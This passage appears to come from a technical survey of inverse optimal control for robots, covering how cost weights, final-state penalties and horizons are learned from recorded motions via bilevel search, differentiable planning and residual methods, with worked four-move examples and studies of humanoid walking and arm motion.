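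The controller plans with a simplified model of the robot's momentum and the forces at its feet. The running cost has terms for upper-body posture, balance, the path of the swinging foot, joint torques and how closely the robot tracks a reference motion. The final-state penalty is the squared distance between the last predicted state and the reference, with a separate weight for each component of the state.

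In each training round the robot took 50 walks of 600 steps each. Cai and colleagues sampled moments from these walks and calculated the cost that the robot actually accumulated from each moment on, discounted by a factor of 0.985 per step. They compared this with the cost that the planner's model assigned to the same recorded actions within its horizon, including the final-state penalty. They then adjusted the weights, along with some correction factors in the model, to bring the two costs closer together. Because they used the recorded actions, they did not have to solve the planning problem again during training.

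The weights in the final-state penalty rose significantly. The measured cost includes what happens after the planning horizon, and the penalty is the only part of the planner's cost that can account for it. Cai and colleagues therefore interpret the rise as an approximation of the cost beyond the horizon. The torque weights also rose, and the weights on the swinging foot fell slightly.

The learned controller recovered better from pushes. Over six trials, the average settling time fell from 0.053 to 0.037 seconds, and the peak error after a push fell by 4.8%. Tracking error over the whole walk fell by only 1.3%. The settling times had a standard deviation of 0.01 seconds, which is large relative to the 0.016-second reduction, given so few trials. Because training changed many weights and the model together, the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the final-state penalty.

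Cai and colleagues chose the running cost that scored the walking, and there was no demonstrator, so this was not inverse optimal control. But the result makes a learned h harder to interpret. The weights rose because the plans were short, not because anyone wanted the robot to match the reference at the last predicted step. A person who plans only a short way ahead may likewise act as if some intermediate state mattered greatly. An observer who fits an h to one such stretch of movement cannot tell whether the person values that state for itself or for what it makes possible next.

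### From the recorded moves back to the weight

In the inverse problem, h sets the costate at the end of the recording, and the optimality conditions carry that value backwards through the whole motion. Anyone who wants to learn θ must therefore decide how to treat h. Jin and colleagues include a given h in their cost, but add that this term "can be either absent" or have features of its own, "with the weights to be learned jointly with θ". Another option is to replace h with a hard constraint on the end state.

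The four-move example can be solved backwards under each of these assumptions. The optimal move was u = w/(θ + 4w), so

θ = w(1/u − 4)

If the observer knows that w = 1, recorded moves of 0.2 give θ = 1, as before. This value is absolute because the known penalty sets the scale of the cost.

If the observer wrongly assumes that w = 2, the estimate doubles to θ = 2. The assumed cost is then exactly twice the true one, so it leads to the same motion from every starting point, and the mistake does no harm as long as θ = 2 is used with w = 2. But the motion changes if someone uses the learned weight in a planner with a different penalty. With θ = 2 and w = 1, the moves shrink to about 0.167 and the point ends at 0.667 instead of 0.8.

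The simulations by Jin and colleagues work in the same way on a larger scale. For the pendulum they fixed h with the factor of 10 shown above. For an arm with two links they used a factor of 100 on the squared errors in the final joint angles and velocities. Their method recovered the absolute weights, 0.5 for each pendulum feature and 1 for each arm feature. It could do so because the gradient of the total cost has the form

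H_1θ + H_2∇h

where H_1 and H_2 are matrices that the observer can compute from the robot's motion. The second term does not depend on θ, and it is what fixes the size of the weights. An observer who assumed a factor of 20 for the pendulum would have arrived at weights of 1.

Fixing h also makes further normalisation a mistake. In the version of the four-move example that penalises distance, rescaling the running weights to sum to one while w stays at 1 changes the cost function, so the point finishes 0.047 from the goal instead of 0.0625. Rescaling the running weights therefore requires rescaling h by the same factor.

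### Assuming that there is no penalty

With w = 0, the formula gives θ = 0 whatever the recorded moves were. In the forward problem, if there is no penalty for missing the goal but there is one for moving, the best plan is to stay put. A point that moves is therefore compatible only with a zero weight, which is a useless answer.

A running penalty on distance can make it optimal for the point to move, but without a penalty on the final state the last move should still be zero, as in Lee's one-step example, because the last input affects only that state. The recording with the distance feature has a last move of 0.0625. Its last optimality condition can then hold only if the effort weight is zero, and the remaining conditions require the distance weight to be zero too. A recording that shows effort at the final step is therefore evidence against h = 0.

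Leaving h out makes more sense for tasks with no particular end, such as the tracking tasks that Obermayer and Muckler studied. *A Data-Driven Approach for Inverse Optimal Control* (2023) also uses a cost with only weighted features over the horizon, and learns the weights from segments of longer trajectories. But even when the cost of the whole motion has no final-state penalty, the costate at the end of a segment is generally not zero, because the demonstrator chose the inputs before the cut taking into account the costs that would come after it.

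### Small errors near the goal

Knowing h does not guarantee a good estimate. Suppose the true weight is θ = 1 and a sensor reports every move 1.6% too small. When w = 1, the true move is 0.2 and the recorded move is 0.1968, which gives an estimated θ of about 1.08, an error of 8%. When w = 10, the true move is 0.2439 and the recorded move is 0.24, which gives an estimated θ of about 1.67, an error of 67%.

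For small errors, the formula multiplies a relative error in the moves by 1 + 4w/θ, which is 5 for w = 1 and 41 for w = 10. This factor is one divided by the distance by which the point misses the goal. A heavy penalty brings the point so close to the goal that the effort weight barely affects the motion, and the observer has to infer the weight from a tiny shortfall. If the errors are random and independent from one recording to the next, averaging helps, but the observer with w = 10 needs about 67 times as many recordings to match the one with w = 1. Errors in the other direction can be worse. With w = 10, moves recorded 2.5% too large give an effort weight of zero, and larger errors give a negative weight.

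The poor estimate matters little if the robot repeats the same task with the same penalty. With θ = 1.67 and w = 10, it ends at 0.96 instead of 0.976. The error has a larger effect in a later task where missing the goal is penalised less, because effort then matters more. With w = 1, the robot ends at about 0.71 instead of 0.8. People who hit the goal more precisely do the task better, but their movements reveal less about how they value effort.

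### Learning under a hard goal

A hard goal is the limiting case. Effort is then the only term in the cost, so its weight doesn't change which moves are optimal. Every positive θ produces the same four moves of 0.25, so the recording contains no information about θ.

Several running features can still compete with one another on the way to the goal. Take the cost with effort weight a and distance weight b again, and require the point to end exactly at 1. For b = a/2, the best moves are about 0.506, 0.259, 0.141 and 0.094. The optimality conditions for the first three steps are the same as before:

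a(u_{t−1} − u_t) = b(1 − x_t), for t = 1, 2, 3

Substituting the recorded values into the first three conditions gives 0.247a = 0.494b, 0.118a = 0.235b and 0.047a = 0.094b, so b = a/2. The fourth condition used to link a to the penalty weight w, but now it only determines the unknown final costate. The common scale of a and b is therefore undetermined, and the observer has to normalise the weights.

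The simulated arm in the vertical plane also has a fixed final pose, so only the ratio of its two torque weights affects the motion. If the demonstrator had a soft penalty that the observer does not know, the observer can also treat the end costate as an unknown, but this discards any information about the scale from the end of the motion.

### Unknown penalties, goals and horizons

The remaining option is to learn h along with θ. In the four-move example, this yields only the ratio θ/w = 1/u − 4. Recordings from other starting points do not separate θ from w, because every optimal move is the same fraction of the starting distance. But a robot needs only the ratio to reproduce the behaviour, so learning the two jointly is safer than guessing w if the learned θ will later be combined with other costs. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*,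 do this for linear systems with quadratic costs and reconstruct the matrices for effort, state and final state. With richer costs, a running term can also sometimes be swapped for part of h without changing the behaviour, as with Suga's product of position and velocity.

Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Control Input Inference of Mobile Agents under Unknown Objective*, studied a problem of nearly the same form as the four-move example. An attacker watches a mobile robot drive to a target and wants to predict its inputs. The robot minimises

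½(x_Nᵀ H x_N + Σ u_kᵀ R u_k)

where x_N is the final displacement from the target, H weights the miss and R weights the effort. The usual freedom of scale applies to H and R together, so Qu and colleagues set H to the identity matrix and estimate R alone. *Observation-based Optimal Control Law Learning with LQR Reconstruction* (2023) makes the same choice.

Setting H to the identity fixes more than the scale. For a state with two components, H contains three independent numbers, and the free scale accounts for only one of them. The other two determine how much an error in one component matters compared with the other, and whether errors in the two interact. Qu and colleagues argue that equal weights are reasonable when the aim is to minimise distance to the target. This is plausible when both components are position coordinates, as in their simulation, but much less so when one is a position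 and the other a speed, because the relative weight then depends on the units as well as the task.

The attacker does not know the target either. In the four-move example, moves of 0.2 from a start at 0 fit both a goal at 1 with θ/w = 1 and a goal at 2 with θ/w = 6. A second start at 0.5 distinguishes the two, because the first cost then produces moves of 0.1 and the second moves of 0.15. Qu and colleagues get extra starts by pushing the robot off course, assuming that it replans from wherever it lands. They fit a straight line to each path and take the point where the lines meet as the target. In their simulation, this gave (6.063, 8.086) for a true target of (6, 8), which is about 1% too far away. In the four-move example, assuming a goal 1% too far away gives an estimate of 1.05 for a true θ of 1 when w = 1, and 1.41 when w = 10.

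An attacker who sees only the beginning of the current drive doesn't know the horizon either. For a plan of N moves, the backward formula becomes θ = w(1/u − N). With w = 1, moves of 0.2 imply θ = 2 if the robot plans three moves, θ = 1 if it plans four, and θ = 0 if it plans five. The same moves could therefore come from a robot that puts more weight on effort and has a shorter horizon, or from one that puts no weight on effort and has a longer horizon. Qu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by estimating R from complete earlier drives, whose lengths they know. They then search for the horizon that best fits the drive in progress.

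## Learning weights by planning again and again

In the four-move example, a formula turns recorded moves directly into a weight. Most robots have no such formula, and the most direct alternative is trial and error. The bilevel method does this in two nested loops:

1. Guess the weights θ.
2. Solve the forward problem for these weights, which gives a planned trajectory.
3. Measure the distance L(θ) between the plan and the recording, for example as the sum of the squared differences at each time step.
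4. Change θ to reduce L, and go back to step 2.

The inner loop is the planner in step 2, and the outer loop is the search over θ. Suppose the recorded moves are all 0.2 and w = 1. A first guess of θ = 4 gives planned moves of 0.125, so L = 4 × 0.075² = 0.0225. With θ = 2, the planned moves are 0.167 and L falls to 0.0044. With θ = 1, L falls to zero.

The simplest outer loops use only the values of L. A common type fits a quadratic surface to the values at several trial points, moves to the lowest point of that surface within a region where the surface is likely to be accurate, and repeats. A full quadratic in four weights has 15 coefficients, so determining it takes 15 values of L (practical versions use fewer). Each value requires a new plan for every recorded motion. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013), in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*,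 identify this repeated planning as the bottleneck.

### Walking paths for a humanoid robot

In 2010, Mombaur, Truong and Laumond used the bilevel method to study how people walk to a given place and end up facing a given direction. They ignored the legs and treated the walker as a single body on the floor, with a position, a heading and three velocities: forward, sideways and turning. The inputs were the three corresponding accelerations. This model can sidestep, as people do when a target is close, or walk forwards along a curve, as they do when it is further away.

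Mombaur, Laumond and Yoshida (2010) had used the same model with weights chosen by hand in *An Optimal Control-Based Formulation to Determine Natural Locomotor Paths for Humanoid Robots*. They penalized time and each squared acceleration. To discourage sidestepping on long walks, they multiplied the penalty on sideways acceleration by 1 + d²/0.5, where d is the distance in metres from start to goal, and by a second factor that grew with the required turn. The first factor is 3 for a walk of 1 m and 19 for one of 3 m. One drawback is that the penalty on sideways acceleration suddenly drops if the robot replans halfway, because d is then smaller.

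Instead of such a factor, the learned cost has a fifth feature, the squared angle between the walker's heading and the direction to the target, which depends only on the current state and the goal. Maroger, Stasse and Watier (2021) list the learned weights in *Inverse Optimal Control to Model Human Trajectories During Locomotion*, where they also fit a similar cost to their own recordings. The table gives both sets of weights, with the second rescaled so that time has a weight of 1.

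| Feature | Weight learned in 2010 | Weight learned by Maroger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 1 |
| Squared forward acceleration | 1.2 | 0.51 |
| Squared sideways acceleration | 0.7 | 2.56 |
| Squared turning acceleration | 1.7 | almost 0 |
| Squared angle to the target | 5.2 | 1.27 |

The 2010 cost function penalises sideways acceleration less than forward acceleration, so the model walks forwards because of the angle feature. Walking sideways to the target, at an angle of π/2, adds 5.2 × (π/2)², or about 12.8, to the cost each second, while time adds 1.

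The cost has no feature for speed. Papadopoulos, Bascetta and Ferretti (2015), in *Generation of human walking paths*, note the 2010 finding that neither forward speed nor jerk seems to matter. That can only hold for short walks. For a straight walk of d metres from rest to rest, the smallest possible integral of squared acceleration over time T is 12d²/T³. With the 2010 weights, the cost is then T + 14.4d²/T³, which is lowest at T ≈ 2.56√d seconds. A 3 m walk therefore takes 4.4 seconds and reaches a plausible 1.0 metres per second, but a 50 m walk takes 18 seconds and reaches 4.1 metres per second, a running speed. According to Maroger and colleagues, no walk in the 2010 recordings was longer than 3.5 m.

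The recordings came from motion capture. The thesis *Unifying nonholonomic and holonomic behaviors in human locomotion* describes experiments that located the boundary between forward walking and sidestepping, and how the resulting data were fitted in the same way. For the inner loop, Mombaur, Truong and Laumond used multiple shooting, which divides the motion into short pieces and solves for all of them together, requiring the pieces to join up. In the related study with hand-chosen weights, such a solver took 0.5 to 0.9 seconds per path. The outer loop was a derivative-free quadratic-surface search.

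They then put the learned cost on the humanoid robot HRP-2, which used it to generate walking paths to given targets. However, Maroger and colleagues point out that the 2010 work gives no numerical distance between the human and generated paths, so the evidence that the generated paths are humanlike is qualitative. Mombaur later extended the approach from paths to whole walking motions. In *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach for the Transfer of Human Walking Motions*, Clever and Mombaur use a model that includes the feet, the upper body and the duration of each phase of a step.

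Maroger and colleagues did measure the distance. They recorded 10 people walking to a table from 10 starting positions and 4 orientations, 400 walks in all, and averaged the 10 people's walks from each start. Their solver could not impose a hard goal, so they added a final-state penalty with four weights of its own. It also could not choose the duration of a walk, so they used three nested loops: one to plan for a fixed duration, one to search over durations and one to search over weights. Planning a path took 1.45 seconds on average, so testing one set of weights on all 40 starts took about a minute. Each fit took at least 36 hours, which is enough to test roughly 2,200 sets of weights if the planner handles one path at a time.

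The fitted model's paths were 0.077 m from the average human paths, compared with about 0.2 m for models with the 2010 weights in the same group's earlier studies. Part of this improvement may be because Maroger and colleagues tested the model on the same average paths they had fitted it to. They could not explain why their weights differ so much from the 2010 weights, but suggested the different solver and their longer walks as possible reasons. The search may also have stopped too early. Before rescaling, three of the nine weights are 10.00, which would be unlikely if the search had adjusted them freely.

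### Getting a gradient from the optimality conditions

A search goes faster if it uses the rate at which L changes with each weight. The simplest way to estimate these rates is to change one weight at a time slightly, plan again and measure the change in L, but with 100 weights this takes 100 extra plans for every update.

A better way uses the optimality conditions. The planned trajectory satisfies them for every θ, so they must still hold when θ changes slightly and the plan changes with it. In the four-move example with w = 1, the condition on the input is 2θu + λ = 0, with λ = −2(1 − 4u). Differentiating both with respect to θ, and writing u′ for the rate at which the planned move changes, gives

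2u + 2θu′ + 8u′ = 0, so u′ = −u/(θ + 4)

At θ = 2, the planned move is 0.167 and u′ is −0.0278. The recorded move of 0.2 is 0.0333 larger, so if u′ were constant, θ would have to fall by 1.2 to match it. Repeating this step takes θ from 2 to 0.8, then to 0.992 and then to 0.99999. But starting from θ = 4, the first step takes θ to −0.8. With a negative effort weight, there is no lowest-cost plan, because making equal moves forwards and back ever larger would reduce the cost without limit. Practical methods therefore limit the size of the step or keep θ within an allowed range.

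Jin and colleagues call the general version of this calculation Pontryagin differentiable programming. They developed it first for discrete time steps and later for continuous time. For discrete steps, let H = θᵀφ(x_t, u_t) + λ_{t+1}ᵀf(x_t, u_t), and let X_t, U_t and Λ_t be the derivatives of the planned state, input and costate with respect to θ. Differentiating the dynamics and the optimality conditions gives

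X_{t+1} = F X_t + G U_t

Λ_t = H_xx X_t + H_xu U_t + FᵀΛ_{t+1} + H_xθ

0 = H_ux X_t + H_uu U_t + GᵀΛ_{t+1} + H_uθ

F and G are the derivatives of f with respect to state and input, and the subscripts on H denote second derivatives. All of these are known at each step once the planner has found its trajectory. The starting state does not depend on the weights, so X_0 = 0. At the end of the trajectory, if h has no learned weights, Λ_{T+1} is the second derivative of h times X_{T+1}.

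These equations are linear in the unknowns, even when the robot's dynamics are nonlinear. They have the same form as the optimality conditions of an LQR problem with state X_t and input U_t, so one backward Riccati-type sweep and one forward pass solve them. The chain rule then gives the gradient of L. The method requires H_uu to be invertible, which Jin and colleagues describe as a mild condition.

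The computation required for this calculation grows in proportion to the horizon, and it needs no further plans. Jin and colleagues timed it against numerical differentiation on cost networks of different sizes. The time for numerical differentiation rose steeply with the number of parameters, while their method could handle 100 parameters. Another option is to differentiate through every iteration of the planner, but this requires storing all the intermediate results. Their method needs only the final trajectory, so any solver can do the planning.

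### Learning from a few waypoints

L can compare the plan with whatever the observer has recorded, so a complete trajectory is not necessary. Jin and colleagues use keyframes, a few positions that the robot should pass at stated times. They used this method for their quadrotor flights through two gates.

The person who chooses the keyframes may ask for a motion too fast for the robot's motors. Jin and colleagues therefore learn a time-warping function along with the weights. In the simplest version, a keyframe set for time τ applies at time βτ on the robot's clock, and β is one more parameter with its own gradient.

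Jin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-link arm. The true cost had four weights, all equal to 3, and the true β was 5. Each keyframe gave only the two joint angles at one moment. With four or more keyframes, the method recovered all five parameters. With three or fewer, the plan still fit the keyframes, but the parameters were wrong. They argue that the keyframes must supply at least as many numbers as there are unknowns. Three keyframes meet this condition, with six numbers for five unknowns, so meeting it does not guarantee that the method recovers the right parameters.

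They also moved the keyframes far away from any optimal trajectory. The method found the closest trajectory it could, but from a new starting position the learned cost brought the arm to within 0.171 of the goal state, much farther from it than with accurate keyframes. A more flexible time warp, with four coefficients instead of one, reduced L on the bad keyframes only from 0.593 to 0.507, so they recommend starting with the one-coefficient warp.

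For comparison, they fitted a smooth curve through the accurate keyframes and used it to generate a motion from the new start. The motion ended 21.6 from the goal state. This is a weak baseline because the curve, unlike the learned cost, contains no information about the goal.

A more serious alternative removes the inner loop and solves for the trajectory and the weights together in one large problem, with the optimality conditions as constraints. For the arm, this gave 509 unknowns and 504 equations, so only the five parameters were free. Jin and colleagues ran it from three initial guesses. L became small, but the weights were far from the true ones, and the motion between the keyframes differed from the true motion. One possible reason is that a trajectory can satisfy the optimality conditions without being optimal, like the pendulum that hangs at rest.

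### The surface of optimal motions

*Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach* describes the same fitting problem geometrically. Each trajectory is a point in a high-dimensional space. With seven features whose weights sum to one, six numbers determine the plan, so the optimal trajectories form a six-dimensional surface. A recording usually lies off this surface because of noise and imperfect behaviour. The bilevel method looks for the point on the surface nearest to the recording. If the surface is smooth there, the line from the recording to that point is perpendicular to the surface.

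In the four-move example with only an effort weight, the surface is a line of plans with four equal moves. The perpendicular from the recorded moves 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 meets this line at the plan where each move equals their average, the 0.234 found earlier.

An earlier method tried to find the nearest point without planning. It collected the derivatives of the features and constraints in a matrix J. For a problem with no inequality constraints, a trajectory satisfies the optimality conditions for some weights and multipliers when the columns of J are linearly dependent, so the method required the determinant of JᵀJ to be zero. Zero is the lowest value this determinant can take, so its gradient is also zero at every trajectory that meets the requirement. The same happens when x = 1 is imposed as (x − 1)² = 0. A gradient-based solver therefore has no reliable search direction near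 the solution.

The Riemannian method keeps the planner and moves along the surface by changing the weights. For a trajectory s and free weights γ, it uses the derivative

∂s/∂γ = −N(NᵀMN)⁻¹NᵀJ_ω ∂ω/∂γ

Here ω is the full list of weights, J_ω contains the gradients of the features, M is the second derivative of the Lagrangian, and the columns of N span the small changes in trajectory that the dynamics and other equality constraints allow. In the four-move example, this formula again gives −u/(θ + 4). The derivative exists only if the surface is smooth, and redundant features can violate one of the conditions for smoothness.

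In the test, one person pointed at a bar five times, each time from a different starting posture. The Riemannian method took 26.7 seconds on average, and the classical bilevel method took 100.2 seconds. Their average errors in the joint angles were similar, at 4.2 and 4.4 degrees respectively, except for one posture where they were 8.7 and 19.9 degrees.

Both methods minimise the same distance and call a planner repeatedly. The paper describes classical bilevel fitting as usually derivative-free, so much of the speedup may come from having a gradient. A comparison with Pontryagin differentiable programming, which also uses a gradient, would show whether the geometric formulation itself adds any speed.

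### Kinks, jumps and local minima

Gradient search fails where changing the weights does not change the plan. Suppose the motor in the four-move example cannot move the point more than 0.2 per step. For every θ between 0 and 1, the planned moves stay at this limit. Above θ = 1 they shrink as before, so the plan has a kink at θ = 1, where the slope of move length against θ changes from zero to −0.04. If the recorded moves are 0.125 and the search starts at θ = 0.5, the gradient is zero and the search stops at once, although the fit is poor and the right answer is θ = 4.

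The Riemannian method smooths such kinks with a barrier, an extra cost that rises steeply near the limit. Adding −0.01 · ln(0.2 − u) for each move changes the planned moves at θ = 0.5 from 0.2 to 0.176 and their slope from zero to −0.013, so the search can start. A smaller barrier distorts the plan less but also brings the slope closer to zero in this example.

Yu and Wang proved that, for convex features, the best motion does not jump as the weights change. Its dependence on the weights can still have kinks, because the set of inputs at their limits can change. Their other results therefore do not require the best motion to vary smoothly with the weights. For example, if L grows at least quadratically away from the true weights, noise of size δ shifts the estimated weights by at most a constant multiple of δ.

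They also study the lowest achievable cost as a function of the weights. In the four-move example without a motor limit, this is V(θ) = θ/(θ + 4). It is concave because each fixed motion has a cost linear in θ, and V is the minimum of these linear functions. One could also avoid the nested loops by searching over weights and trajectories together and accepting only trajectories whose cost exceeds V by at most ε. Yu and Wang prove that as ε shrinks to zero, the best solutions of this relaxed problem approach solutions of the bilevel problem, at least along a subsequence.

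Without convexity, a small change in the weights can switch the plan to a different route. Suppose a robot can reach a door by a 4 m route that passes close to some glassware or by a 6 m route that avoids it. If the cost is the length plus a penalty θ for passing close, the short route costs 4 + θ and the long one costs 6, so the plan switches at θ = 2. If the recorded person took the long route and the search starts at θ = 1, small changes in θ do not change the plan, so the gradient is zero. A derivative-free search can find the switch, but only if it tries a value above 2.

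The planner can also fail by returning a local minimum or another point that only satisfies the optimality conditions. If it leaves the pendulum hanging at rest for every θ, the outer loop gets a poor fit and a zero gradient, even when it could otherwise find the right weights. If the planner finds the swing-up from some initial guesses but not others, L changes for reasons unrelated to the weights.

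Even if the planner is perfect, L can have several local minima in θ. In the arm-pointing test, the classical and Riemannian methods found very different weights for one starting posture, which the paper attributes to local minima. Starting the search from several guesses helps, but it multiplies the number of plans to compute.

### Judging the fit on the motion itself

The main advantage of repeated planning is that it measures the fit by the motion the learned cost produces. Residual methods avoid this planning by looking for weights for which the recording nearly satisfies the optimality conditions, but those weights can still produce a motion far from the recording, as in the tests by Bečanović and colleagues.

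The result still depends on how the observer defines distance. If one person walks along a straight line at 1 metre per second and another at 1.2, they are a metre apart after five seconds, although their paths are the same. Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded about a thousand walks by seven people, at speeds from 0.61 to 1.69 metres per second. An observer who compared positions at equal times would attribute such differences to the weights. Maroger and colleagues therefore compare positions at equal percentages of the walk, and the time warp in Jin and colleagues' method can correct for a constant difference in speed.

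Papadopoulos and colleagues remove time from the model and compare the paths using the discrete Fréchet distance. If two people each walked along one of the paths without turning back, adjusting their speeds to stay as close together as possible, this distance would be the largest gap between them. This approach works well for predicting where someone will walk, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that has to hand over a cup at the right moment.

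## Learning weights from the conditions for optimality

Residual methods skip the repeated planning. They substitute the recorded motion into the optimality conditions, which leaves only the weights and costates unknown, and solve for both. In the four-move example with the distance feature, this gave four linear equations with the solution a = 1 and b = 0.5.

Those equations agreed because the recording was exactly optimal. Suppose instead that a sensor reports the moves as 0.5, 0.26, 0.12 and 0.06. The equations become

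0.24a = 0.5b

0.14a = 0.24b

0.06a = 0.12b

0.06a = 0.06

No a and b satisfy all four equations, so the observer chooses the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the two sides, which are a = 0.88 and b = 0.44. The ratio is still almost exactly 2 to 1, but both weights are 12% too small. Smaller weights shrink both sides of the first three equations, which reduces the difference between them whether or not the weights are closer to their true values.

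For a general robot, the residual to minimise is

Σ ‖∇_x[θᵀφ(x_t, u_t)] + Fᵀλ_{t+1} − λ_t‖² + Σ ‖∇_u[θᵀφ(x_t, u_t)] + Gᵀλ_{t+1}‖²

where F and G are again the derivatives of the dynamics with respect to state and input. This is a convex quadratic function of θ and λ together. An ordinary least-squares solver can therefore minimise it in one go, with no risk of stopping at a poor local minimum.

### From shopping to manipulation

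The method started outside robotics. *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, 2011) considers a decision-maker who repeatedly solves a convex optimisation problem while some known parameter changes. One example is a shopper who buys different amounts as prices change. The paper simulated 200 purchases of five products and fitted a quadratic utility function, although the shopper's true utility had a different form. The fitted function had a relative error of 6% on new data.

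To rule out useless answers such as all-zero weights, these methods usually fix one part of the cost that the observer already knows. In the shopping example, this is the money spent.

In another example, closer to robotics, they simulated an MPC controller for a linear system with ten state variables, four inputs and a limit on each input. They fitted a quadratic function of the next state to the controller's first 100 steps, then used it as the final-state penalty in a simpler controller that plans one step ahead. Over 1,000 steps, the simpler controller had an average cost of 173.4, compared with 173.0 for the original. The running cost was known, so the residual method had to learn only the penalty, which represents the cost beyond the horizon.

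In 2012 Puydupin-Jamin, Johnson and Bretl extended the idea to costs added up over a motion, and used it to analyse how people walk. Johnson and colleagues then adapted it to continuous time, where the unknown costate is a function p(t). They treat the weights and p(t) as the state of an artificial system whose input is the rate of change of p(t). The squared residual becomes a quadratic running cost, so finding the best costate is itself an LQR problem, which they can solve with one Riccati equation and one small least-squares problem.

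They compared this method with three that plan repeatedly, including the bilevel method, on three simulated systems: a linear system with quadratic costs, a simple vehicle that steers as it moves, and an elastic rod held at both ends by robot grippers. The rod settles into a shape that locally minimises its elastic energy, so the weights to learn are its stiffnesses. The table gives averages over 50 trials.

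| System | Residual method: time | Error in weights | Bilevel method: time | Error in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic | 4 s | 0.00000006 | 280 s | 0.070 |
| Vehicle | 2 s | 0.00003 | 448 s | 0.033 |
| Elastic rod | 1 s | 0.00004 | 95 s | 0.034 |

Johnson and colleagues gave every method perfect measurements, which is the best case for a method that differentiates the recording and treats the result as exact. They did test one kind of imperfection by adding to the true cost some terms that the features could not express. When these terms were small, the residual method still recovered the cost better than the others. When they were large, all four methods did about equally well.

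### Contacts and limits

Manipulation adds constraints from contact. A robot that slides a box, for example, has to keep its hand against the box and cannot push it through the table. In 2017, Englert, Vien and Toussaint applied the residual idea to such tasks and called the method inverse KKT.

Each constraint adds a multiplier to the optimality conditions. For an inequality constraint, such as "the hand may touch the table but not enter it", the multiplier must be zero while the hand is in the air and nonnegative while the hand touches the table. The recording shows when the hand is touching the table, so the observer knows which multipliers to set to zero. The others are extra unknowns, and the equations remain linear in them.

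The extra unknowns reduce what the recording can reveal. Suppose the motor in the original four-move problem cannot move the point more than 0.2 per step, and the recorded moves are all 0.2. With w = 1, the condition on the input is

0.4θ − 0.4 + μ = 0

where μ is the multiplier of the limit. Any θ from 0 to 1 satisfies this for some μ that is not negative. An observer who forgot the limit would leave out μ and conclude that θ = 1. The demonstrator may have cared much less about effort, and simply had a weak motor.

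### The recovery matrix

A residual method that keeps every costate has many unknowns. For the two-link arm, with four state variables and 2,000 time steps, it has to solve for 8,000 costate values to learn only two weights. Jin and colleagues eliminate all the costates but one, which also lets them learn the weights from part of a motion.

To see how, write Φ_x and Φ_u for the derivatives of the features with respect to state and input. The optimality conditions become

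λ_t = Φ_x θ + Fᵀλ_{t+1}

0 = Φ_u θ + Gᵀλ_{t+1}

Suppose the observer sees a window of the motion that starts at step t. The condition on its first input involves only θ and λ_{t+1}. When step t+1 arrives, the observer uses the equation for the costate to replace λ_{t+1} by Φ_x θ + Fᵀλ_{t+2}, and adds the condition on the new input. Continuing in this way for l steps gives

H(t, l) [θ; λ_{t+l}] = 0

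H is the recovery matrix. If H_1 is the part that multiplies θ and H_2 the part that multiplies the costate, each new step updates the matrix to

[H_1 + H_2Φ_x, H_2Fᵀ]

[Φ_u, Gᵀ]

with the new rows at the bottom and all derivatives taken at the new step. (Jin and colleagues number the inputs differently, which shifts the indices.) With r features and n state variables, H has r + n columns however long the window is. For the arm, that is six.

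In the four-move example with the distance feature, the unknowns are a, b and a single costate. The first recorded move, 0.5, gives the row (1, 0, 1), which means a + λ_1 = 0. After the second move, 0.25, the matrix has the rows

(1, −1, 1)

(0.5, 0, 1)

and the costate is now λ_2. Subtracting one row from the other gives 0.5a − b = 0, so b = a/2. Two moves are enough to find the ratio of the weights, although the point has covered only three quarters of the distance.

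### Why the last costate has to stay

The remaining costate accounts for all the cost after the window, including any final-state penalty, so the observer does not need to know the penalty, the horizon or the rest of the motion.

The same holds in the version of the example with a hard goal, where the first two moves, about 0.506 and 0.259, also give b = a/2. Only the costate differs, at −0.518a with the hard goal and −0.5a with the soft penalty.

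Leaving out this costate amounts to assuming that nothing after the window matters. In the example, setting λ_2 to zero leaves the equations a = b and 0.5a = 0. If the weights must sum to one, least squares gives 0.47 for effort and 0.53 for distance, so the demonstrator appears to care more about distance. The true weights are 0.67 for effort and 0.33 for distance.

Because the costate is unknown, the window cannot determine the scale of the weights. If the window reaches the end of the motion and the observer knows the final-state penalty h, the last costate is ∇h(x_{T+1}) and the scale can be determined. The cost that Jin and colleagues use for their theory has no final-state penalty, so the costate at the end is zero.

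### What the rank reveals

The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows. If the candidate features include all those in the true cost, the true weights and costate are a nonzero solution of the equations, so the rank of H is at most r + n − 1. If the rank equals this value, every other solution is a multiple of the true one, so the weights are correct up to scale and irrelevant features get a weight of zero.

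A lower rank means that several sets of weights explain the window. A longer window may help, because new steps never lower the rank if the matrix F is invertible. But if the features are redundant, the rank stays too low however long the window is.

If the rank reaches r + n, the only solution is zero, so no weights can explain the motion. With perfect data, this proves that a feature is missing. In the example, dropping the distance feature leaves the rows (1, 1) and (0.5, 1), whose rank is 2, the number of columns. After only one move, the observer could not have detected the missing feature, because the costate could take whatever value satisfied the equation.

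Each step adds one row per input, so with m inputs a window needs at least (r + n − 1)/m steps, rounded up. This is two steps in the example and three for the arm with its two torque features. Each extra candidate feature raises the required rank by one, which is why irrelevant features made the arm's windows longer.

Noisy rows are almost never exactly dependent, so the rank of H can't be used directly as a test. Jin and colleagues use the singular values of H instead. The smallest measures how far the best choice of weights and costate is from satisfying all the equations, and the second smallest measures the same for the best independent alternative. They lengthen the window until the second smallest is at least 100 times the smallest, then compute the weights by least squares. In the arm test, a higher threshold gave longer windows but little extra accuracy.

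### Two tests

The first test used a noise-free linear system with two state variables and one input, over 100 steps. The true weights were 0.507 and 0.845 on the two squared state variables and 0.169 on the squared input. Jin and colleagues compared the recovery matrix with older residual methods, starting the window at five different points.

The recovery matrix gave the correct weights after about 20 steps, wherever the window began. The older methods needed about 25 steps when the window began at step 1 and about 60 when it began at step 3. For windows that began at steps 6, 54 and 84, they settled on the same wrong weights (0.018, −0.382 and 0.924) until the window reached the end of the motion. Those weights make effort the most important feature, when it was actually the least important, and reward the system for moving its second state variable away from zero.

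The later windows are an extreme case, because the system moves mostly in the first ten steps. By step 54 it is barely moving, and even rounding errors made the recovery matrix's estimates fluctuate slightly, while real sensor noise would have overwhelmed the signal.

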